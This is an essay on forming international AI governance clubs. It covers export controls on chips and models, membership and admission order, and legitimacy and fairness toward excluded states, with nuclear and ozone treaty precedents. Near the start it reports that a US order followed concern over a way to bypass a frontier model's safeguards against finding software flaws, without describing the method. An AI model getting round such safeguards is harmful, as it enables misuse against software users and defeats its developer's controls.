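On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that led it to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details.

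An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which limit the model's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

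No ally had broken a promise. The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese laboratory, so no foreign government could have done anything to avoid it. A club benefit is meant to reward good conduct, and it is much less effective if members can lose it for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a state and following the club's rules costs it 6. If compliance guarantees access, the state gains 4 by joining. If there is a chance q that the supplier cuts it off for the whole year even though it complies, the expected gain is 10(1 − q) − 6, so joining is worthwhile only if q is below 40 per cent. If the state must also give up a domestic project worth 3 a year, making it more dependent on the supplier, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

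am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, also said the suspension had raised the question of technological sovereignty, and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. One such comment doesn't show that allies will turn away from American models. But a founding group that wanted to reassure them could write down the grounds for suspending access, promise advance notice except in an emergency, and let someone other than the supplier hear appeals.

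### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 makes it less certain that a country is safer relying on chips in its own data centres than on a model on an American company's servers. The chips look safer because officials in Washington cannot switch them off by sending a letter. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, the department wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

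The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The rule requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another place under American chip restrictions. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, 750 H100s would take almost three years to complete a GPT-5-sized training run. Data centres that share their work count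 as one, so a customer can't get round the limit by splitting a training run between linked sites.

The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American authorisation to start using covered chips for a restricted customer, even if it imported the chips for another purpose. Sellers must check who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator won't provide this information, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

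Any club whose main benefit is access to chips needs a rule like this. Otherwise, a member could buy chips and rent them to an outsider, who would get the benefit without accepting the obligations, and the member would make money by undermining the club.

The rule has a serious fault as a way of recruiting other states, though, because a government that tightened its own controls would not automatically earn better treatment for local firms. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them to China. Singapore was not exempted, even though it had signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, eleven months earlier. American companies with data centres in the five countries are exempt if they file reports, so the exemption depends on a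 company's nationality.

The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports in response. This resembles Nordhaus's tariff on countries outside a club, except that there is no club for them to join. The same document formally repealed the Biden administration's tiered export rule, which came closer to offering conditions a state could meet.

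China reacted much as Falkner would have predicted. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in reply. But the United States had not offered to restore China's access if it accepted safety rules, so the reaction doesn't show how China would respond to such an offer.

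### Two agreements that dealt differently with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its minimum participation rule required ratification by at least 11 states, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, before it could take effect. It came into force on 1 January 1989, and members then had a year to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later restrictions covered exports to non-members and imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits could qualify for an exemption, so outsiders knew what they had to do to keep trading.

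These restrictions made it pointless for a manufacturer to move to a country outside the treaty to sell back to members. The restrictions alone did not bring everyone in. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the treaty.

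Falkner points out that no country challenged the restrictions under the GATT or the WTO, largely because all the major economies had accepted the treaty. The penalties and payments therefore worked on the remaining states after the most powerful ones had agreed. A founding group for AI that left out China or the United States would have to use the same tools to bring in one of the most powerful states, which would be harder.

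The Information Technology Agreement, which governments announced in Singapore in December 1996, took the opposite approach to outsiders. Its participants promised to remove tariffs on computers, telephones, chips and similar goods if states accounting for about 90 per cent of world trade in these products joined by the following April. The first signatories accounted for a little over 80 per cent, but enough others joined in time, and the tariff cuts began in July 1997.

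The tariff cuts apply to imports from every WTO member, including those that never signed. A country outside the agreement can sell computers to participants free of tariffs and still tax the computers it imports. Low (2011), in *WTO Decision-Making for the Future*, explains that participants can accept this if the countries outside are too small to affect the market, because their absence then does no real harm. He would reserve the term free-rider for a country whose absence can make the agreement collapse. Many outsiders also have a reason to join even if they aren't punished for staying out, because removing a tariff makes computers cheaper for their own businesses.

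A participant that gains 100 from the trade agreement might gain 101 if one more small country joined, so it can easily accept that country staying out. Members of a ban on dangerous training can't treat a small country the same way, because an outsider with 1 per cent of world trade might host a data centre able to build the forbidden system, and the damage would not be limited to 1 per cent. If members sold chips to outsiders on equal terms, just as the trade agreement extends its benefits to outsiders, they would be helping to equip the states that could defeat the ban.

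A 90 per cent threshold would also work differently for a training ban than for a tariff agreement. Participants with 90 per cent of the trade in computers have secured about 90 per cent of the possible tariff cuts. But if the world's AI compute totals 20 million H100 equivalents, states with 90 per cent of it would leave outsiders with about 2 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A threshold for a training ban would have to consider how much compute any one outsider could assemble, as well as the total held by outsiders.

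### Low's conditions for letting some states go ahead

Patrick Low, an economist at the WTO Secretariat, wanted to rescue the organisation from its own decision rule. The WTO normally decides by consensus, which means that one objection can stop everybody. Under a critical-mass decision, a large enough part of the membership goes ahead inside the organisation and the others take on no new duties. Low supported this on conditions meant to protect them:

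1. Enough members support a proposal to make it worth considering, and its sponsors explain why they need this method.
2. The agreement does not enrich participants by imposing larger losses on everyone else. If it raises total welfare but harms some countries, the winners find a way to compensate them.
3. Non-participants receive the same trade benefits as participants.
4. Any member can take part in the talks, and any member can join later without paying an extra price for entry.
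5. Participants report to the whole organisation, which can review whether a growing economy should now take on the obligations.
6. The whole membership approves the final agreement by consensus, without picking apart its details.

Low would let the participants decide when enough of them have joined, since each will watch closely who else is in. He was unsure whether the membership should also have to agree before negotiations start.

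The conditions on open entry and regular review would suit AI well. Low suggested using numerical criteria to judge when a country is ready for more obligations. For AI, these could be the size of a state's largest data centre or the length of time its best developer lags behind the frontier. Accession talks would start when a state reached a set level, before it could train a dangerous system.

Giving outsiders the same benefits as members would work for safety tests but would rule out a club that reserves chips for its members. Low's last condition needs a parent organisation with a settled membership. The WTO fills that role for trade, but AI has no comparable organisation. If the founders sought consensus at the United Nations, any government that opposed a training cap could block it. Low's requirement to compensate the losers is harder to dismiss. A state that gives up a data centre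 industry because it can't get chips suffers a real loss, and the Montreal Protocol's fund is a precedent for compensating part of it.

### The order of admission

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom advised founders who want deep cooperation to begin with the states that want it most and admit more reluctant ones later. This can produce the same final membership as admitting every state at the start, but the rules end up stricter.

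A small example illustrates the logic. Six states prefer obligations of depth 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2, where zero means no agreement. Each state likes an agreement less the further it is from its preferred depth. All members accept the same depth of obligation. They vote on changing it one step up or down at a time, and more than half of them must vote for a change.

If all six states found the group together, they start at a depth of zero and need four votes to go deeper. The states at 10, 9, 8 and 4 vote for each step until the depth reaches 4. Only three states want to go further, so the group stops there. The table shows what happens when the three most willing states begin alone.

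| Stage | Members' preferred depths | Votes needed for a change | Depth agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 10, 9, 8 | 2 of 3 | 9 |
| First admission | 10, 9, 8, 4 | 3 of 4 | 9 |
| Second admission | 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 | 3 of 5 | 8 |
| Third admission | 10, 9, 8, 4, 3, 2 | 4 of 6 | 8 |

The same six states end up at a depth of 8 instead of 4. Any depth from 4 to 8 is stable for them, because a change needs four votes and at most three members want to move in either direction. A group that starts from zero stops at 4, while the one that began with the willing states is already at 8 when the sixth member joins.

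The result depends on how the members vote. If the six voted on a single package, with no agreement as the only alternative, the willing three could propose a depth of 7. The state that prefers 4 would accept it, since 7 is closer to 4 than zero is, and starting small would then gain only one point. Admitting another state could also undo the deep rules. If a seventh state prefers a depth of 1, four of the seven members want to go lower, and the depth falls from 8 to 4. Requiring five votes out of seven would prevent this, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

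A bigger difficulty is that the reluctant states might not join. The state that prefers a depth of 2 is 2 points from its ideal with no agreement and 6 points from it at a depth of 8, so it will enter only if membership brings other benefits worth more than 4 points. The state that prefers 3 needs more than 2 points, and the one that prefers 4 needs more than 1 point to enter at a depth of 9. Beginning with the willing therefore works only if the group has club benefits to offer, and the last states to enter need the largest benefits.

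The historical evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. Six countries founded the European Communities in the 1950s, and Britain, which had stayed out, had to accept most of their existing rules when it joined in 1973. The GATT also deepened among a few rich economies before it became nearly universal. But in both cases the founders differed from later members in wealth and trade as well as in willingness to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol became stricter as it gained members, moving from a 50% cut in the main chemicals to a complete phase-out. This happened because scientists found more damage and companies found substitutes, neither of which depended on the order in which states joined.

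### Whether the advice suits AI

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advise admitting states in order of willingness, but for a training cap, capability matters more. Suppose the states that prefer depths of 10, 9 and 8 are middle powers with no frontier developer, while those that prefer 4 and 2 are the two leading builders. The middle powers could agree on a depth of 9, but their rules would not apply to any frontier training run. If the two builders founded the group and each kept a veto, they would stop at a depth of 2, and later members who wanted to go deeper could not overrule them.

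Neither order produces a strict rule that covers the builders. The willing states can still do useful work first, such as developing tests and ways to inspect data centres, if that makes strict rules easier for the builders to accept. A serious accident could also change what a builder wants. If the state at 2 came to prefer 8 overnight, a tested text ready for it to sign would help.

The other worry is that admission may be too slow. The GATT and the WTO added about two members a year between 1948 and 2015. China joined the Montreal Protocol four years after it was signed, which was fast for a treaty. But a list of the states able to train frontier AI models may stay accurate for only two or three years.

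Suppose one more state becomes capable each year and the group admits one every two years. Even if the group starts with every capable state inside, never loses a member and never turns down an applicant, three capable states will be outside it after six years.

The founders of a cap should therefore negotiate first with the outsiders closest to building a dangerous system, before those states can build one and even if they are the most reluctant. Access to chips also gives the founders the most influence at that stage, because a state that still needs chips has more to lose. The order should be different for the other two agreements. For common testing standards, it makes more sense to begin with the largest markets, and a warning system can accept any state able to report incidents reliably.

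### Signs that widening has failed

The clearest sign that the incentives are failing is that no other state joins. Founders could set a date for reviewing membership, perhaps two years after the agreement takes effect, since their list of capable states would need revising by then. They should look at who has joined as well as how many. Pax Silica grew from nine signatories to 24 in about five months, but none of the newcomers added a frontier developer. For a cap, twenty accessions by states without large data centres would matter less than one by a state that was about to build them.

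Weakened rules are harder to detect because governments rarely announce the change. A group may leave its limit on training unchanged while granting more exemptions, giving longer notice of inspections or letting members test their own models. Publishing the number of exemptions and inspections each year would make the change visible, as would comparing the strictest obligation that every member follows in practice with the one in the founding text.

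A state that the group has cut off may also be able to rent enough chips elsewhere or make its own, which would leave it little reason to join. This is likely to happen sooner if the group's controls are broad and give the state no way to regain access.

A rival group can grow alongside the first, as Pax Silica and the China-led WAICO both did in 2026. Each side may then lower its demands to attract undecided states. The groups could still warn each other of incidents and compare their tests. A cap on training would be harder to maintain, because a builder that disliked one group's limits could seek protection, customers and chips in the other.

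## What narrow membership costs in fairness and legitimacy

A government choosing between rival AI governance groups will compare the chips and customers each can offer, but it may also ask what right the founders had to write rules for anyone else. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has that right.

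An institution can have legitimacy without fairness, or the reverse. Founders who are good at publicity might persuade most of the world to accept rules that are unfair to poor countries. Most governments might also distrust a fair group because it met in Washington or Beijing.

People also disagree about where legitimacy comes from. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished between two sources of legitimacy, participation by the people and solving problems for them. Researchers call these input and output legitimacy, or procedure and performance (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*). Supporters of a small founding group usually promise results, while critics usually object to the procedure, so both can be right without answering the other's argument.

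### What gives a group the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of an institution's right to rule. If an institution needed the consent of every state, any dictatorship could deny it legitimacy. Requiring only the consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy may have no real choice. Staying out of the WTO, for example, would hurt it so much that joining is hardly voluntary. Elected governments also answer to their own voters and not to the foreigners their decisions affect. A worldwide democracy would solve that problem, but the world lacks the institutions and the shared public debate to run one.

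The point about weak democracies applies directly to an AI club that withholds chips from non-members. The greater the benefits of membership, the less a country's decision to join shows that it thinks the rules are fair. It may sign because its banks and hospitals can't manage without the members' chips.

Buchanan and Keohane propose a fuller standard. An institution has a good claim to rule if:

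1. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it.
2. It does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
3. It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
4. It follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.
5. It gives outsiders the information to judge it, and lets them challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

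They do not treat the conditions on injustice, benefits and procedures as strict requirements. An institution that fails one or two of them can still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct the failure.

How much legitimacy a founding group needs depends on what it does. Two states that only warn each other of incidents make almost no rules for anyone else, so they need hardly any. Members that enforced a training cap by denying chips to outsiders, and perhaps by sabotaging their projects, would be ruling people everywhere, so they would need far more.

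The US–China agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would have trouble with consent, because only one founder is a democracy and India, Brazil, Germany and Japan would have had no part in writing it. It would do well on benefits if it worked, but openness would be difficult because inspectors would have to protect trade and military secrets. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. They accept that secrecy is sometimes necessary but want the institution to justify it. By that test, the White House would need a better reason than it has given for not publishing its framework for evaluating AI models.

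A more demanding view is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this includes nearly everybody, because we can't tell whom a decision will affect before we know which options are on the agenda. For a technology that might kill everyone, no founding group, however large, could meet the principle. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that some researchers argue that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition. If they are right, their argument also supports a small group that wants to stop superintelligence from being built. Its members would be preventing an imposition, and it isn't obvious that they need everyone's permission to do so.

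Buchanan and Keohane don't require everyone affected to take part. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens need a common legal order to treat each other justly. He thinks international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their results, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. His argument about interdependence would be weaker if one laboratory could endanger every country.

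Technical skill doesn't entitle the states that can build advanced AI to write the rules for everyone else either. As Rost notes, the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing more than other people gives someone the right to command them. A cap on training can't work without the states that build the systems, which is a good reason to invite them but gives them no authority over the rest.

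### Four losses

Critics of a narrow founding group make four main complaints:

1. People exposed to the risk have no voice in decisions about it.
2. The founders write rules that suit themselves.
3. The members keep the benefits.
4. Outsiders who never accepted the rules comply with them less.

The complaints about voice, self-serving rules and benefits are moral claims. If they are valid, they would still be valid even if every outsider obeyed the rules. The complaint about compliance is empirical and could turn out to be false.

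Leaving states out of the rule-making can lead to rules that allow more danger. Suppose a new system would bring a member state a gain of 9 and an outsider a gain of 1, while a catastrophe would bring each a loss of 100. The member would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 9 per cent, and the outsider only 1 per cent. If members alone wrote the rules, they could therefore approve a project with a 5 per cent risk, which outsiders would reject. These numbers are invented, but the builders of a system will usually gain more from it than people elsewhere, who could suffer just as much if it went wrong.

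Founders can favour themselves in less obvious ways. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, lets companies keep their existing models, which favours American companies. Such a clause may still be defensible if the United States would refuse to join without it.

Outsiders' complaint about being denied AI's benefits is strongest when members withhold something harmless, such as a tool for reading X-rays. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it can. So the members' wealth would not by itself oblige them to share medical AI. Outsiders have a better argument if the members have stopped them from building their own, because the members then caused the shortage.

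Another objection concerns power that members never use. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which Rost summarises, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person is kind. A government that could cut off a foreign hospital's AI without giving reasons, as the United States did for a time in June 2026, has that power.

### Who is outside, and what they object to

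In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body on AI examined which countries had taken part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, or 61 per cent of the UN's 193 members, had taken part in none. Most of those 118 were in the global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

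The count overstates the exclusion in one respect, because it gives a small island state the same weight as India. China and India, with over a third of the world's people, had each joined at least one initiative. Most of the seven initiatives also produced only statements of principle, so countries lost little by missing them. Since then, ten African countries have been among the first to sign up to the China-led WAICO. The count is still a fair indication of which countries would probably be absent if the usual participants started to write binding rules.

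In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centered on the UN and for help in building developing countries' AI capabilities. They wanted access to the technology as well as a share in decisions. A government with little AI of its own may see a rule against spreading advanced chips as a way to keep it from catching up.

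Some scholars doubt that giving poorer countries a seat would be enough. In a 2022 paper on the global South's role in AI governance, Marie-Therese Png described a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from poorer countries but don't change the arrangements that harm them. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Png and William Isaac criticised companies for using poorer countries as testing grounds and as a source of cheap labour for labelling data. A group that worked only on preventing a catastrophe could succeed completely without changing either practice.

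China's government makes a similar case. Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Fourteen months later, China agreed to hold talks on AI with the United States alone. The talks are consistent with Li's position as long as they produce only warnings and exchanges of views, which take nothing away from other countries. If the two governments agreed on a training cap and enforced it on others, they would be doing what Li warned against. Other countries have reason to doubt that China would raise the same objection to a group it helped found, though its interest in opposing groups that exclude it doesn't make the objection wrong.

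### Do people comply less with rules they find unfair?

Most of the direct evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compare the groups' answers. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, surveyed 978 officials from 35 international organisations. Each official read a description of an imaginary organisation and judged how far its member states would comply with its rules. The descriptions varied in whether a few powerful states dominated decisions or every member could take part.

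The researchers scored the answers from −2 for no compliance to 2 for full compliance. Open decision-making raised the average score by 0.145, and replacing public criticism of violators with economic sanctions raised it by 0.170. Stronger monitoring and the use of outside experts had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

If the two main effects add up, officials would expect about the same compliance with an open organisation that can only criticise (a score of 0.180) as with a dominated one that can impose sanctions (0.205). A founding group might then make up for unfair procedures with stronger penalties. But only 8.4 per cent of the officials invited took part, and staff of international organisations may think better of open procedures than governments do. The officials were also predicting how members with little influence would behave, and non-members might react more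 strongly.

An effect of 0.145 is small, at less than 4 per cent of the whole scale, but it could matter more for a training cap because every supplier has to cooperate. Suppose a cap fails unless six states all refuse to sell chips to an outsider, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all six refuse is 26 per cent. If fairer procedures raised each state's chance to 84 per cent, the chance that all six refuse would rise to 35 per cent.

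Dellmuth and colleagues studied what makes the public trust international organisations. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some people heard one favourable statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and a control group heard none. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

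| Favourable statement about | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Its effect on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.460 |
| Open decisions | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Success in solving problems | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

Equal say had the smallest effect, which was statistically significant only when the researchers combined their results for security, the economy and climate change. In the security tests, which are probably the closest to a cap on dangerous AI, only open decisions and the effect on democracy made a clear difference. This is a bigger problem for a small group of governments that wants to negotiate in secret than for one that publishes what it does.

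This experiment is a limited test of exclusion. Participants heard only good news, and Dellmuth and colleagues expect bad news to have larger effects. No participant was told that their own country had no seat. Confidence in an institution is also only indirectly linked to a government's decision to obey it.

Two climate studies measured support for small groups more directly. Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, had representative samples of Americans and Indians evaluate climate agreements with varying features. Support for small clubs tended to be low, but it rose when a club combined special benefits for members with sanctions on outsiders. Falkner expects outsiders to resist such sanctions, so a design that raises public support within member states may be less accepted elsewhere. Linköping University reports a survey by Matthias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi of almost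 a thousand people at UN climate talks. Support for clubs was weak among respondents from every part of the world, although people who attend UN talks are more likely than most to believe in those talks.

Together, the surveys show that exclusion probably reduces acceptance, but they provide little evidence of how much it reduces compliance. The nuclear record is better evidence of how governments behave under unequal rules.

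### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons. These are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

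In return, members without weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. Every member also commits to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented it as identical texts in August 1967. The draft had no end date and no article requiring disarmament talks. After other countries, notably Mexico, objected, the two powers added a disarmament article, strengthened the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and limited the first term to 25 years, though members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. States without nuclear weapons were able to improve the deal because the two powers needed their signatures.

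The main complaint since then has been that the five privileged states' promise to disarm has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" after India's tests in 1998. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

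China once shared this complaint, denouncing the NPT as a way to preserve the superpowers' monopoly. It joined only in 1992, as one of the five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons.

Resentment has not kept many states out of the treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but nearly every other state is a member. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason, since American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged states. Still, the record is evidence against a strong claim that states won't obey unequal rules. The members that secretly broke the rules, such as Iraq and Libya, seem to have cared more about their security and ambitions than about fairness.

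Unfairness has probably done more harm when members tried to make the rules stricter. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, the nuclear agency wrote a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state may decide whether to accept it. Brazil announced in 2008 that it would take on no further obligations under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt objects to stricter inspections while Israel remains outside the treaty. These governments may have other reasons for refusing, but they can credibly justify their refusal by pointing to the broken bargain.

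This would be a more serious problem for a cap on AI training. An atomic bomb needs roughly the same amount of plutonium as it did in 1970, but better training methods let the same number of chips train a more capable model every year. A training cap would have to become stricter to remain equally safe, so its founders would have to keep asking for new concessions from states that already resented the earlier ones.

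### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Some nuclear rules began with a much smaller group of countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven supplier countries (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began to meet privately in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Countries that only bought nuclear technology were not included. The group had grown to 15 suppliers by the time it published its guidelines in 1978.

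Developing countries complained that a closed club was adding conditions to the technology the NPT had promised them. The club, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has nevertheless grown to 48 members. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s, and China in 2004. It also became stricter. Since 1992 its members have required most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, instead of only the ones that use the imported goods.

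The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably the best precedent for a group that starts small, adds members and deepens its rules. But it has mostly admitted states that had become suppliers themselves, and about three quarters of the world's countries are still outside it. Many of those countries depend on its decisions when they want to build a reactor.

The group damaged its own case in 2008 when, at American urging, it exempted India from the inspection rule. India had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons, yet it gained access to the nuclear trade that other countries had given up weapons to get. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, such an exception counts against an institution because it departs from the purpose for which the institution asks others to obey. India applied for membership in 2016. The group decides by consensus, so China, which itself joined late, can block India's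 entry, and it has opposed it on the ground that India is outside the NPT.

### Whether a club of great powers can gain legitimacy

An institution can also lose acceptance if it includes everyone but achieves too little. Falkner explains that some scholars defend clubs of great powers on this ground. The UN climate convention put wide participation and fairness between rich and poor countries ahead of results. As emissions kept rising, its poor performance weakened its standing, especially with the United States. A club inside the convention could give the great powers a privileged place in negotiations in exchange for accepting special responsibility for solving the problem. Smaller states might accept these privileges if the full membership still had to approve the club's proposals.

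Falkner thinks a small climate club could help restore a regime's legitimacy, but he doubts it could fully reconcile fair procedure with good results. Adding the countries most vulnerable to climate change would make the club fairer, but it would also bring the old disagreements into the smaller group. Developing countries have also objected to informal meetings of a few leaders, as they did at Copenhagen in 2009. The great powers mainly wanted the freedom to set their own targets, and they didn't need a club for that.

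AI has no universal regulator that a club could answer to. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can make binding rules. A club could report to them, but their approval would not have the legal force that Falkner's argument assumes.

Great powers that receive privilege in exchange for responsibility must also take on that responsibility. Scher and colleagues' draft would meet this condition because the United States and China would have to stop their own most advanced training before they stopped anyone else's. The NPT met it only in part, because the five nuclear powers got their privilege at once but set no date for the disarmament they promised. In the current US–China talks, neither government has accepted any limit on training, so neither has earned a special position in writing such limits for others.

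### When the other defences hold

Defenders of a narrow start often say that waiting for everyone would be worse, because a few companies would go on making the important decisions or nobody would set any rules. Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for grim alternatives supports this defence only if a wider negotiation would take too long and the founders are working to correct the exclusion.

The danger of waiting depends on the risk of catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose that opening the talks to all states would delay a cap by three years. If the yearly risk without a cap is 4 per cent, the risk over those three years is 11.5 per cent. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the three-year risk is only 0.3 per cent, and a fairer negotiation might well be worth the delay. Nobody knows which yearly figure is closer to the truth. Urgency is a poor reason for exclusions that save no time, such as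 keeping the finished rules secret.

Another defence of narrow membership is that universal institutions also reflect power. Five states can veto UN Security Council decisions, and the United States alone has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions. In trade talks, a few governments have often settled the main terms before the full membership saw them. Buchanan and Keohane cite research finding that poor countries consented only nominally to the Uruguay Round's trade rules, because their alternatives were so unattractive. They also argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside one.

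This is a good answer to the claim that a UN negotiation would be fair. But a seat can still matter, as Mexico and other states showed when they changed the NPT. The defence is strongest when the excluded states could not have influenced the text anyway, and weak when the founders will later need their help, because those states could then have bargained for something.

Founders can also argue that preventing a catastrophe serves outsiders. If a cap stops a disaster that would have killed people in Nigeria, it protects them whether or not Nigeria voted for it. This is a strong defence of a cap if the danger is real and the cap works. But it justifies only the clauses needed for prevention. A rule that denied outsiders safe medical AI would need a different justification.

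It also assumes that outsiders would weigh danger against benefit as the founders do. In the earlier example, outsiders gained little from a new system and so wanted less risk than its builders. A country with few doctors might expect to gain more than most from advanced AI and accept risks that a rich country would not. The founders can't learn a country's view by working out what would be good for it.

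## Giving excluded states a voice and a share

Founders can ask other governments what risks they would accept, but asking achieves little if the answers can't change the rules. A small founding group would face the same question as the UN. At a UN summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the global South real power over AI rules instead of "a performative seat at the table" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

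A remedy gives outsiders real influence if they can use it to change a rule, block a decision or keep a benefit that the founders would rather withdraw. Otherwise it mainly improves the group's appearance. The table applies this test to seven remedies, and its last column is a judgment.

| Remedy | What outsiders get | Cost in speed or depth | Real influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Votes for groups of states | Slower decisions, and possibly weaker rules | Yes, if the votes can block something |
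| Observer rights | Early information and a chance to speak | Little, except where the group needs secrecy | Rarely |
| Published reasons | Grounds for challenging a decision | A little time, and some risk to secrets | Only if someone can hear an appeal |
| Open accession criteria | A known way in | Founders lose some freedom to refuse applicants | Yes, if one member can't block a qualified state |
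| Benefit sharing | Money, services or computing power | Money, and perhaps the spread of dangerous abilities | Over benefits, if the treaty guarantees them, but not over rules |
| Review dates | A chance to renegotiate | Uncertainty about future rules | Yes, if the founders' privileges expire |
| Reporting to a universal body | A public hearing | Time, and some loss of secrecy | Not at present |

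### Observers, reasons and entry criteria

Observers attend meetings and may speak, but they don't vote. Observer status is most useful to outsiders while the members are still drafting. Tanner and colleagues describe how the G7 brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into its 2026 summit as partner countries, but the G7 may not invite back a partner that displeases it. A founding treaty could give observers firmer rights, such as receiving every draft 60 days before a vote and putting items on the agenda.

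When a state loses something because of a decision, published reasons help it dispute that decision. The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave their governments no details to dispute. Where the reasons involve secrets, the group could give the affected state the full version and publish a shorter one. But members can explain a bad decision clearly and still refuse to change it, so reasons help most when an independent panel can overturn the decision.

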